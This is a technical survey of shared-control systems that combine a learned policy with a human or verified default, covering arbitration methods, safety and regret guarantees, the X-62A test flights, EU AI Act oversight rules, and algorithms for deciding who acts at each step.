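# Combining a learned policy with a human-specified default: methods and guarantees

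## The parts of a combined decision system

In a combined decision system, two policies share control of the same task. One is learned from data or by trial and error, and nobody has verified what it does in every situation. The other is a default that people wrote down, proved correct or carry out themselves, and it applies unless the system selects something else. Examples include a wheelchair with steering assistance, a screening program that passes some skin images to a dermatologist, and a crop-management rule that a computer revises from past records.

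Several fields study such systems, mostly under different names. Control engineers write about safety filters and nominal controllers, roboticists about shared autonomy, reinforcement-learning researchers about baseline policies, and theoretical computer scientists about algorithms with predictions. The parts are much the same in every field, so one set of terms can describe them all.

### A car with two drivers

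Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, simulated a car that either of two drivers can steer. The road is a three-lane grid, and each cell is clear road, grass, stone or another car. The car moves forward one row at every step, and whoever is in control picks left, straight or right. Driving onto grass incurs a penalty, hitting stone a larger one, and hitting another car the largest. The machine driver learned by trial and error on roads that start out without traffic. The human driver, also simulated, makes a noisy estimate of the penalty for each cell ahead and steers toward the one with the lowest estimate.

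Before each step, a third component chooses which driver acts. Its inputs are the traffic level, the types of cells around the car, and which driver acted last. The last driver matters because switching drivers carries its own penalty.

The machine here is the *learned policy*, π_L, and the human is the *default*, π_D. The *arbiter* chooses which of them drives, and the resulting driving is the *combined policy*, π_C. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues treat the two drivers symmetrically, as members of a team. Calling the human the default adds to their model the convention that the human drives unless the arbiter has a reason to choose the machine.

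### States, values and regret

The usual model for decisions in sequence is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five ingredients.

- A state s describes the situation. For the car, it lists the traffic level, the cell under the car and the three cells it can enter next.
- An action a is one of the options open in that state.
- The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s.
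- The reward r(s, a) is the immediate payoff. A cost c(s, a) is a reward with its sign reversed, so authors who count costs look for small totals.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include any history that affects what happens next. For example, if a human driver steers worse after an hour at the wheel, the state must include time at the wheel.

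MIT's course-notes chapter *Markov Decision Processes* also interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The expected length of the process is then 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an expected length of 100 steps. Tasks of fixed length, such as the car's, don't need discounting.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward to expect from state s onward under that policy:

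V^π(s) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …], starting from s and following π.

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same total when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. V^L, V^D and V^C denote the values of the three policies above, and Q^L, Q^D and Q^C denote their action values.

An example in the MIT notes shows the difference between V and Q. A machine can wash, paint or eject an object. Ejecting a painted object gives a reward of 10, ejecting an unpainted one gives 0, and washing or painting gives −3. Painting a clean object succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose the default is to eject whatever is in the machine, and there is no discounting. For a clean object, V^D = 0. Painting once and then returning to the default gives Q^D = −3 + 0.8 × 10 = 5. A single departure from the default therefore improves the expected return by 5 in that state, and calculating this doesn't require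 finding the optimal policy.

Regret measures a learner over a whole period. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of one episode (one drive, say) under policy π, and let π_k be the policy in use during episode k. Over K episodes with T steps in total,

Reg(T) = Σ_k [J(π_k) − J(π_ref)],

where π_ref is a comparison policy that somebody has to choose. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the best of all policies. For the car, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues use the best way of switching between the two given drivers, which is a lower bar. A learner can have no regret at all in this second sense and still hit a stone that neither driver would have avoided.

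### What can serve as the default

The simplest default is a written rule. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025), for example, uses a controller that plans as if every future disturbance were zero. This assumption is unrealistic, but the resulting behaviour is predictable.

A verified controller is a rule that has been proved to meet its specification. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) describes a car that must stop before an obstacle and has a braking manoeuvre in reserve. The manoeuvre doesn't help the car finish its journey. A default like this, which serves only to keep or restore safety, is called a *fallback*.

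When the default is a person acting in real time, it exists only as that person's behaviour, so any formula for it is an estimate. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, estimate a wheelchair user's policy from data, and their guarantees depend on the user continuing to behave as estimated. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that repeated takeovers by a machine do not change drivers' habits, but concede that they often do.

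In the remaining case, the default is logged behaviour. The people who acted are no longer available, and often nobody wrote down the rule they followed. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, name dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as areas where this happens. They estimate π_D from the same records that the learner trains on.

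The design of an arbiter depends most on the states in which it can consult the default. A written or verified rule returns an action for any state, any number of times. A live driver can respond only to the current situation, and each handover takes some of the driver's attention. A log covers only the states and actions that people tried. The reasons for keeping a default also vary, from safety to information that only the human has.

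### Ways of sharing control

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes arbitration as settling "who controls what and when". Six arrangements cover most of the literature. In the table, a_L is the action the learned policy proposes and a_D is the default's action.

| Way of sharing | How the action comes about | In a car |
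|---|---|---|
| Switching | The arbiter picks a driver from the state, before either proposes an action | The human drives in traffic, the machine on an empty road |
| Overruling | The arbiter executes a_L if it passes a check, and otherwise replaces or corrects it | The brakes come on when a command would leave too little room to stop |
| Blending | The arbiter executes (1 − α)a_D + αa_L, with a weight α between 0 and 1 | The steering angle lies between the two commands |
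| Changing the default only in some states | π_C copies π_D except where the data justify a change | A fleet revises its driving rule for roads with many recorded trips |
| Asking | The learner requests an action from a mentor, usually in unfamiliar states | The machine passes a strange junction to the human |
| Advising | A person receives a_L and follows it with probability θ, the *adherence*; otherwise the person takes a_D | A navigation system suggests a turn |

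Switching and overruling both leave one policy in charge, but an overruling arbiter evaluates a particular command, while a switching arbiter, like the one in the two-driver car, chooses a driver without information about what that driver will do. In Borquez and Fisac's terms, an overruling arbiter consists of a monitor, which scores the command, and an intervention scheme, which selects what to execute.

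Blending has two meanings. The formula in the table averages the commands themselves, which makes sense for speeds, forces and steering angles. Jansen and colleagues mix probabilities:

π_C(a | s) = b(s)π_D(a | s) + (1 − b(s))π_L(a | s).

The system then randomly selects one whole action to execute, with probabilities that depend on both policies. Their weight b(s) increases with confidence in the human, whereas α in the table increases with reliance on the machine. In their wheelchair, a solver computes the assisting policy from a model so that the blend meets given safety and performance requirements, so this policy is not learned. The more recent *SAPS* (2026) does use a learned policy, combining an operator's commands with the output of a pretrained robot model that takes in camera images and a written instruction. Farhadi and colleagues also describe parallel control, in which, for example,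 the human positions a robot hand while the robot sets the grip. One can treat this as blending with a separate weight, 0 or 1, for each component of the action.

Changing the default only in some states needs no arbiter at run time. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, arbitrate during training, using a fixed dataset, to produce a single policy that follows the default wherever the uncertainty was high.

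Asking and advising both involve a person, but they differ in who makes the final decision. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid decision systems, uses the example of a dermatologist looking for melanomas. In one arrangement, an orchestrator sends each image to either the machine or the doctor, and the recipient decides alone. In another, the machine classifies every image and the doctor accepts or rejects the answer, perhaps using knowledge of the patient that the machine lacks. The doctor is then the arbiter, and an engineer cannot set the adherence θ by hand.

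### Four kinds of guarantee

A guarantee for a combined system is an inequality about π_C. It depends on an assumption about the world and on a comparison policy, and changing either can make a strong guarantee weak.

**The system never leaves a safe set.** Let Ω be a set of states in which the fallback can keep the system for ever. The guarantee reads:

if s_0 ∈ Ω, then s_t ∈ Ω for all t,

whatever the learned policy proposes. Ω is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car at full speed one metre from a wall has not crashed, but no braking will save it, so it is outside Ω. The arbiter enforces the guarantee by executing an action only if the next state lies in Ω under every disturbance that the model allows.

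The guarantee holds only if this model is right about the dynamics, the size of the disturbances and the sensors. Borquez and Fisac call the conditions under which it is right the filter's operational design domain. A filter built for dry asphalt still intervenes on a wet road, but its guarantee no longer holds. The comparison policy is the fallback, because its abilities determine Ω. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), any fallback will do as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether it will succeed. With a less capable fallback, fewer states count as safe, so the arbiter intervenes sooner and allows less freedom of action.

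**The result is no worse than the default, with a stated probability.** Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write this in a form equivalent to

Pr(V^C(s_0) ≥ V^D(s_0) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

ζ is the permitted shortfall and δ the permitted chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, at most one dataset in twenty would lead the method to a policy that falls short of the default by more than ζ. This probability is over datasets, not individual drives. V is an average, so individual drives can go badly even under a policy that satisfies the inequality. The guarantee assumes that the records come from the same process in which the new policy will act. Because the inequality compares the new policy only with the default, a policy that satisfies it can have the same flaws as the default. Galesloot and colleagues point out that "safe" in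 this branch of research has meant roughly as good as a baseline presumed to be safe.

**The cost is at most a fixed multiple of a comparison cost.** For a problem instance I, such as one particular sequence of disturbances, let OPT(I) be the lowest cost that anyone could achieve with the whole instance known in advance. The guarantee is

J(π_C, I) ≤ κ · OPT(I) for every I.

The textbook case is ski rental. Skis cost 1 per day to rent and B to buy, and the skier does not know how many days n the season will last. A skier who knew n would pay min(n, B), and κ measures how much more the skier pays without knowing it.

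When the method uses learned advice, there are two multiples to report. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define *consistency* as the multiple of the optimal cost guaranteed when the advice is exactly right, and *robustness* as the multiple guaranteed however wrong it is. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026), on buying energy at changing prices, instead defines consistency as costing at most (1 + ε) times as much as following the advice. The two definitions agree when the advice is optimal. If the advice costs ten times the optimum and ε is 0.1, the second definition permits eleven times the optimum, and only the robustness bound can limit the cost further.

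Bounds of this kind often hold without any assumptions about probabilities, since they cover even instances that an adversary picks. But they assume that the cost function includes everything that matters, and Zhao and colleagues note that it usually omits the resources needed to run and retrain the predictor.

**The regret grows more slowly than time.** In symbols,

Reg(T)/T → 0 as T grows.

Regret is measured against the comparison policy, π_ref. If it grows like √T, the total is about 100 units after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and about 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) expects any reasonable algorithm's average regret to approach zero. The car example assumes that both drivers keep their policies, that the number of states is finite, and that episodes repeat, so a collision adds to the loss and the next drive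 starts afresh. The last assumption may fail in practice, since a real collision may leave no next drive.

None of the four guarantees implies the others. A car that stops and stays parked never leaves its safe set, but it makes no progress. A perfect copy of a reckless driver satisfies the second inequality with ζ = 0 but may leave the safe set. A controller that incurs exactly twice the optimal loss on every drive meets the third with κ = 2, but its regret grows linearly with T. A learner whose regret grows like √T may still hit stones throughout its first hundred drives.

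## Why the default is kept

The guarantee a system needs depends on why people kept the default. The reasons are largely independent, so a system can fully address one without addressing the others.

### Nobody can check the learned policy everywhere

The toy car has so few states that a computer can try them all. With four types of cell and four cells in view, there are 4⁴ = 256 combinations for each traffic level. A policy whose input is a black-and-white picture of only 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible inputs, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

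Conventional software can also have a huge number of inputs, but engineers can write requirements, trace each line of code to one of them, and measure how much of the code their tests run. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why these methods don't work for a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from data, and nobody can read its weights as instructions. Every input also activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

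Mathematical proof doesn't yet provide the missing assurance. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification scales badly to large models, and that it is hard to specify what such a model should do. They add that a model's high benchmark score doesn't establish that the vehicle using it behaves correctly.

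The remaining way to check a learned policy is to test it on sampled trials. A policy that fails with probability p per trial passes all of n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once n exceeds about 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which the policy will be used.

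The policy's own confidence score cannot serve as the check either. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU* that a model can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen, and that its self-assessment shares its blind spots. They are presenting their own company's product, but the argument does not depend on the product. It also counts against using a second copy of the learned policy as the backup, since both copies fail on the same inputs.

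Keeping the default for this reason requires the safe-set guarantee. Proving that guarantee involves verifying the fallback and the arbiter rather than the learned policy, and engineers can keep the fallback and the arbiter simple enough to verify.

### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force faced this problem when it let learned agents fly a fighter aircraft. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes tests by the school and DARPA, the defence research agency. The agents flew the X-62A VISTA, an experimental jet, in dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler writes that aviation had historically prohibited machine learning because of high risk and "lack of independent control".

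Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, so the flights could be approved without proof that the agents were safe. The team made 21 test flights, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

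The 21 flights are weak evidence about the agents. Even if none of them needed a disengagement and all were independent trials of one system, the true rate of flights needing a disengagement could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. They were not trials of one system, because the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights.

The fact that the switch has never been used is no evidence that it works, because a broken switch would have produced the same record. To test it, somebody has to press it, preferably at an awkward moment and while the agent is doing something wrong. The pilot must also notice the problem in time. If the aircraft approached each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, 2,000 feet left about 1.1 seconds.

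### What the reward leaves out

A learned policy can work as designed and still do harm, because its reward omits something that the default protects. Suppose a farm's written rule leaves a strip beside a stream unsprayed. Each year, spraying the strip would raise the yield by €200 and do €300 of damage to the stream, but the records contain only yields. A learner will therefore estimate a gain of €200 from spraying, when the true result is a net loss of €100. More records of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

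The "no worse than the default" guarantee doesn't help here, since it compares yields too. If somebody can name the omission, they can add a constraint, such as never spraying within ten metres of water, and the arbiter can enforce it. If nobody can, the remaining protection is to stay close to the default. Suppose the combined policy departs from the default in at most a fraction ε of episodes. Nothing changes in the other episodes, so for any omitted quantity m,

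expected total of m under π_C ≥ expected total of m under π_D − ε · R,

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible totals. With ε = 0.02 and a range of €300, the expected loss is at most €6. The bound needs no knowledge of what m is. But the same arithmetic caps the improvement in yield, so this protection is expensive when the reward was right all along.

The argument also assumes that the default accounts for whatever was omitted. The strip may date from a pesticide that nobody sells any more. A rule's age is some evidence that it has a purpose, but asking the person who wrote it is better.

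### Errors that cannot be undone and knowledge nobody recorded

Low regret does not protect a system when one error can end the process. The system then needs a safe set or, if nobody knows in advance which states are dangerous, a mentor to ask.

A person may also be worth keeping as the default because they have information the machine lacks. A dermatologist who knows the patient's history can outperform a machine that is better at reading images. In such cases, the guarantee has to compare the combined policy with the actual person. A policy fitted to records of the doctor's decisions imitates the doctor without that extra information, so outperforming it shows little about whether the combined policy outperforms the doctor.

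### Law, certification and responsibility

Unlike the other reasons for keeping the default, legal duties still apply once the learned policy becomes good. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and watch for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

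Article 14 requires an arbiter that people control, but it doesn't require a person to make every decision or to be better at the task than the machine. An engineer might write this as a guarantee that, once a person intervenes, π_C = π_D within τ seconds, whatever π_L does. The law sets no value for τ. The "safe state" is the harder part. A skin-screening program can stop and leave the images for the doctor, but an aircraft in flight can't reach a safe state by switching off, so it needs a fallback.

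These duties do not apply yet. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties, citing late technical standards among its reasons. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, so anyone building an override now has the legal text but no harmonised standard for it.

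The role of each component in a combined system also matters legally under the amending regulation. Under recital 7, an AI system has a "safety function" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation or performance optimisation alone doesn't count. So a learned arbiter intended to prevent collisions has a safety function, but a learned policy intended only to save fuel does not.

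The Act applies to aircraft indirectly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. In response, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow.

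In the conference paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a learned component works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The amount depends on how much anyone relies on the component. A software tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on them unchecked. Keeping a default can therefore make approval easier if the default actually checks the learned policy.

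The FAA, the American regulator, began with a case of this kind. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides, so the function falls in the second-lowest of five assurance levels, and the FAA and the company could work out what evidence to require without much at stake. EASA at first would not accept learned components at the two highest levels. It also does not relax its requirements for a component merely because it sits inside a larger system.

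Regulators also want somebody to be responsible. Grosvenor and colleagues note that air traffic controllers stayed responsible for keeping aircraft apart when the FAA fielded an AI-based airspace management system in September 2026. This is a good reason to keep a person who has the time and information to change the outcome, but holding somebody responsible for a decision they had one second to reverse only shifts the blame to them.

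### What a default costs

The most obvious drawback of keeping the default is that the system performs worse whenever the default takes over in a state that the learned policy would have handled better. This happens often when the default is cautious.

A human default also requires a person's attention. Each X-62A flight needed a pilot to watch the agent, though the pilot never had to stop it during the dogfights. A system that needs a full-time supervisor saves no labour, and the supervisor spends most of the time waiting.

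When an arbiter hands over difficult cases, the supervisor takes control in the hardest seconds of the task without having steered in the minutes before. The handover can then cause an accident that neither driver, human or automated, would have had alone. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

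The least visible drawback of keeping a default is false reassurance. A rule can go out of date without anyone editing it, as when a braking routine tuned for new tyres runs on worn ones, and any guarantee measured against the rule then becomes less useful. A person can also fail as a safeguard by approving whatever the machine proposes. As the adherence θ approaches 1, the combined policy becomes the learned policy with only nominal human approval, and the organisation may have relaxed its other checks because it believed a human was watching.

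### When to drop the default

If the learned policy is better in every state, keeping the default seems pointless. That is nearly right, but "better" needs care. Suppose a route has two junctions, A and then B. From A to B the learned policy takes 4 minutes and the default 3. From B to the destination they take 5 and 10. The learned policy is faster from A, at 9 minutes against 13, and also from B. Yet using the default at A and the learned policy at B takes only 8. The default has nothing to contribute only when no single use of it helps:

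Q^L(s, a_D) ≤ V^L(s) in every state s.

No way of switching between the two policies can then beat the learned policy alone. If the values also count everything that matters, and the states include everything the person can see, the case for dropping the default is strong. Each takeover at best leaves the expected result unchanged, and keeping the default "to be safe" makes it worse. Only the legal reason for keeping the default remains, because Article 14 does not exempt systems that outperform their supervisors.

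The trouble is that the condition covers every state, and the lack of that knowledge was the first reason for having a default. In practice somebody has to decide from estimates. Let p be the chance of a dangerous error by the learned policy per drive, d the chance that the default catches it, and H the harm this averts. Let f be the chance of a needless takeover, c its cost (including handover accidents), and w the cost of supervision per drive. The default pays for itself if

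p · d · H > f · c + w.

If d = 0.9, H = €100,000, f = 0.02, c = €50 and w = €5, the default costs €6 per drive. It is worth €9 per drive when the learned policy makes one dangerous error in 10,000 drives, so it should stay. Its worth falls to its cost at one error in 15,000 drives. By the earlier rule, showing at 95% confidence that the learned policy's error rate is no higher than that takes about 45,000 representative drives without a dangerous error, which a fleet of taxis could manage. If the harm is a thousand times larger, the number of drives needed rises to 45 million, and for an error that nobody can undo there may be no acceptable way to collect the evidence.

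In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Some defaults can be kept even when no person is involved. For example, a drone without a pilot can still carry a verified landing routine that runs without a human paying attention or taking over.

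## Choosing who acts at each step

The policy that acts now affects the state in which the arbiter must next choose between the learned policy and the default. Switching is therefore a control problem in which the arbiter's actions are the two policies, and a choice that looks good for one step can lead to worse results later.

### Following the policy with the higher value

Suppose that the arbiter knows V^L and V^D exactly and that switching between policies carries no penalty. A simple rule is to give control in each state to the policy with the higher value. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) proves that, in every state, the resulting policy is at least as good as each policy the arbiter chooses from. A random mixture with fixed weights has no such guarantee, and one bad policy can make the whole mixture perform badly.

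The proof is short. Let V^max(s) be the larger of V^L(s) and V^D(s), and take a state where V^L is larger, so that the learned policy acts. Its value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing with it:

V^max(s) = V^L(s) = E[r + γV^L(s′)] ≤ E[r + γV^max(s′)].

The inequality holds because V^max is never below V^L, and the same argument works where the default acts. Now apply the inequality again at s′, then at the state after that, and so on. Each application replaces an estimate of the future with a reward that the combined policy really collects, and after n steps the part still to be replaced has shrunk by a factor of γ^n. In the limit,

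V^C(s) ≥ V^max(s) for every s.

In practice the arbiter has only estimates. Suppose each one is within e of the true value in every state. The arbiter can then pick a policy whose true value is up to 2e too low, if one estimate is e too high and the other e too low. It can make this mistake at every step, and the discounted losses add up to 2e + 2eγ + 2eγ² + …, so

V^C(s) ≥ V^max(s) − 2e/(1 − γ).

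With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 can cost as much as 20.

Nobody can check an estimate in every state of a large problem. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that needs estimates to be accurate only on average over the states the combined policy reaches. The algorithm builds the arbiter one time step at a time. It runs the arbiter built so far to reach typical states, estimates how well each policy would finish the episode from there, and uses the estimates to choose who acts next. On simulated robot-manipulation tasks, the combined policy was at least as good as the best single policy in every case, and significantly better in several. The natural way to get the estimates is to let each policy finish some episodes, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous in a car with an unchecked learned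 policy.

The rule also misses some good combinations. On the earlier route with two junctions, it picks the learned policy at both, although using the default at A would save a minute. V^L and V^D each give the value of following one policy for the rest of the trip, so they undervalue a policy that is useful for only a single step.

Cheng and colleagues prefer to look one step ahead and score each action by its immediate reward plus V^max in the next state. At A this gives 3 + 5 = 8 minutes for the default's road and 4 + 5 = 9 for the other, so the arbiter finds the better route. Looking ahead never does worse than either policy alone. But Cheng and colleagues give a problem in which the simpler rule does better, so neither rule is optimal in general.

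### Paying for control and for handovers

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues compute the best switching policy, and they charge for handovers. Their model has three costs per step:

- c_e(s, a), the environment's cost for action a, such as hitting a stone
- c_c(d), the cost of having driver d in control, such as the human's attention
- c_x(d′, d), the cost of switching from driver d to driver d′.

The model is a Markov decision process with two layers. In the upper layer, the arbiter looks at the state and the previous driver and picks the next driver. In the lower layer, that driver picks an action a with probability p_d(a | s), and the road responds. Let v_t(s, d) be the lowest expected cost from step t onward when the state is s and d drove last. After the final step, L, nothing remains to pay, so v_{L+1} = 0. Every earlier value follows from the one after it:

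v_t(s, d) = min over d′ of { c_c(d′) + c_x(d′, d) + Σ_a p_{d′}(a | s) [c_e(s, a) + E v_{t+1}(s′, d′)] }.

The d′ that gives the minimum should act. If the penalty for switching back is high enough to rule it out, the same recursion gives the best time for a single switch, such as a clinician's handover to an algorithm.

When switching drivers has a cost, picking the driver with the lower cost at each step can be worse than not switching at all. Suppose that on a calm road the machine costs 1 per step and the human 3, including the human's time. On a busy road the machine costs 8 and the human 4. Each switch costs 3. If the road alternates between calm and busy at every step, picking the lower-cost driver each time costs 1 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 11 for every two steps, while the machine alone would cost 9 and the human alone 7.

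Now suppose the arbiter is given the length of each calm or busy spell in advance. If the machine is driving and a busy spell of n steps lies between two long calm ones, keeping the machine incurs a loss of 8n, while switching to the human and back incurs a loss of 4n + 6. The arbiter should switch only if the busy spell lasts at least two steps. If the human is driving and a calm spell of m steps lies between two long busy ones, keeping the human incurs a loss of 3m, while switching to the machine and back incurs a loss of m + 6. The arbiter should switch only if the calm spell lasts more than three steps.

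Who should act depends on who is already acting. For example, a long calm stretch may contain a single busy step. If the machine is driving, it should carry on, at a cost of 8, because handing over to the human and back would cost 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If the human is driving, the human should take the busy step and then hand over, at a cost of 4 + 3 = 7, because handing over at once would cost 3 + 8 = 11.

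These thresholds treat each spell separately, so the arbiter needs the full recursion when spells are short and close together. The table shows the recursion worked backward through a drive whose four steps are busy, calm, busy and busy. Each entry gives the lowest remaining cost and the choice that achieves it.

| Step | Road | If the machine drove last | If the human drove last |
|---|---|---|---|
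| 4 | Busy | 7, switch to the human | 4, keep the human |
| 3 | Busy | 11, switch to the human | 8, keep the human |
| 2 | Calm | 12, keep the machine | 11, keep the human |
| 1 | Busy | 18, switch to the human | 15, keep the human |

On the calm step, whichever driver has control should keep it. At step 1, the machine should yield control even though the busy spell lasts only one step, because another begins two steps later. Keeping the machine in control would give a total loss of 8 + 12 = 20, while switching gives 3 + 4 + 11 = 18.

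When the spell lengths are unknown, the recursion averages over them. For example, a busy spell that ends after each step with probability 1/2 lasts two steps on average. If a long calm spell follows, bringing in the human for the busy spell saves 8 on average and adds 6 in switching costs.

The higher-value theorem also holds with switching costs, as long as the state records which policy acted last and each policy's value includes any cost of switching to it.

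### Learning how the human drives

The recursion requires the probabilities p_d(a | s), which nobody knows in advance for a human driver. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues learn them over many drives with an algorithm called UCRL2-MC. Before each drive, it counts how often each driver took each action in each state, and how often each possible next state followed. Around each distribution estimated from these counts, it builds a confidence set of all distributions within a certain distance. This distance shrinks like 1/√N after N observations, but is large enough that, with high probability, all the true distributions lie in their sets.

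The algorithm then runs the recursion optimistically, using the distributions in the sets that give the lowest expected cost. A driver with little experience of heavy traffic therefore gets a low cost estimate there and is chosen to drive. If the driver is good, the choice was worthwhile, and if not, the new observations shrink the set and correct the estimate. On a real road, a machine that drives badly in heavy traffic would keep being chosen there until it had made enough mistakes to correct the estimate.

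The sets are also very wide at first. With the lane simulation's dimensions and δ = 0.05, the set for a driver in a particular state still excludes nothing after 1,000 drives if the arbiter has seen that driver in that state fewer than about 40 times.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against the best switching policy satisfies

Reg(T) ≤ ρ_1 L √(|A||S||D| T log(|S||D|T/δ)) + ρ_2 L|S| √(|A| T log(|S||A|T/δ)).

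Here L is the length of a drive, T is the total number of steps, |S|, |A| and |D| are the numbers of states, actions and drivers, and ρ_1 and ρ_2 are constants.

The term with ρ_1 comes from learning how the drivers behave, which requires estimating |A| action probabilities for each of the |S||D| pairs of state and driver. The term with ρ_2 comes from learning how the road behaves. It has a factor of |S| outside the square root because each action can lead to any of |S| next states. Both terms grow roughly like √T.

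The lane simulation has about 1,875 states, three actions and two drivers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the road term in the bound is about 30 times the driver term. The bound is also very loose. With the constants set to 1, the road term after 200,000 steps is about 14.5 million, whereas a car that hit another car at every step would lose only 2 million. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in the long run, but gives no useful limit on its size in any experiment of this length.

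For a single pair of drivers, learning the drivers and the road separately gives a slightly higher bound than UCRL2, a standard algorithm that treats their joint effect as one unknown. Separate learning helps when many teams drive on similar roads, because they can pool what they learn about the road. With N teams, the road term in the bound grows like √N, while running UCRL2 separately for each team gives a bound that grows like N. For ten teams in the lane simulation, again ignoring constants and logarithms, pooling cuts the total bound by more than half.

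The simulation matches this pattern. Each drive lasts 10 steps, and the penalty is 2 for grass, 4 for stone and 10 for another car. In heavy traffic, a fifth of the cells are cars. The simulated human's judgement is noisy enough to confuse grass with road but seldom a car with road, so the human does relatively well in traffic. The machine is near-optimal without traffic.

Over 20,000 drives, UCRL2-MC learned to use the machine in low traffic and to bring in the human as traffic increased. It performed about as well as UCRL2, and the regret of both grew sublinearly with time, while the regret of either driver alone grew linearly. With ten teams of differently skilled humans and 5,000 drives per team, pooling the road data across teams worked much better than running a separate UCRL2 learner for each team. All the human drivers were simulated with fixed behavior, so the experiment gives no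 evidence about how people react to repeated handovers.

An arbiter can also learn without seeing the agents' individual actions. The manager in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, by Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, learns the value of giving each agent control in each state by observing only the state, which agent it put in control and what happened next. The agents can even move differently. In a grid world, one agent took a single step per turn while another took three, which could not be interrupted. The manager clearly outperformed other ways of running the team. But because it never separates an agent's habits from the environment's response, less of what it learns carries over to a different team.

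### Training the machine for the states it will get

In the lane simulation, the machine learned to drive alone before the arbiter was added. If the human will take over in heavy traffic, the machine could train on other roads instead. But the arbiter determines which states the machine handles, and the best arbiter depends on what the machine can do.

Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, therefore train the machine's policy, called the actor, together with the arbiter. A critic estimates the expected cost in each state if the machine acts next and if the human does. The arbiter usually gives control to whichever has the lower expected cost, but occasionally picks at random to keep learning.

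Training has two stages. In the first, the machine learns from records of the human driving alone, before it controls anything. This works only if the human has at least occasionally tried every action the machine might take. In the second stage, the human and the machine drive together, and training changes the machine's policy only at steps where the machine had control. The second stage is included because handovers may change how the human drives, which records of solo driving cannot show.

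Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of three-lane road, with three sets of weaknesses. In one scenario, the human overlooked cars and the machine could not recognise grass. The trained pair did better than either alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the time. In another, the machine recognised everything, but using it incurred a penalty, to represent a human who wants to stay in charge. The machine was then in control about 25% of the time, and in the example drive shown, it took over only to avoid danger.

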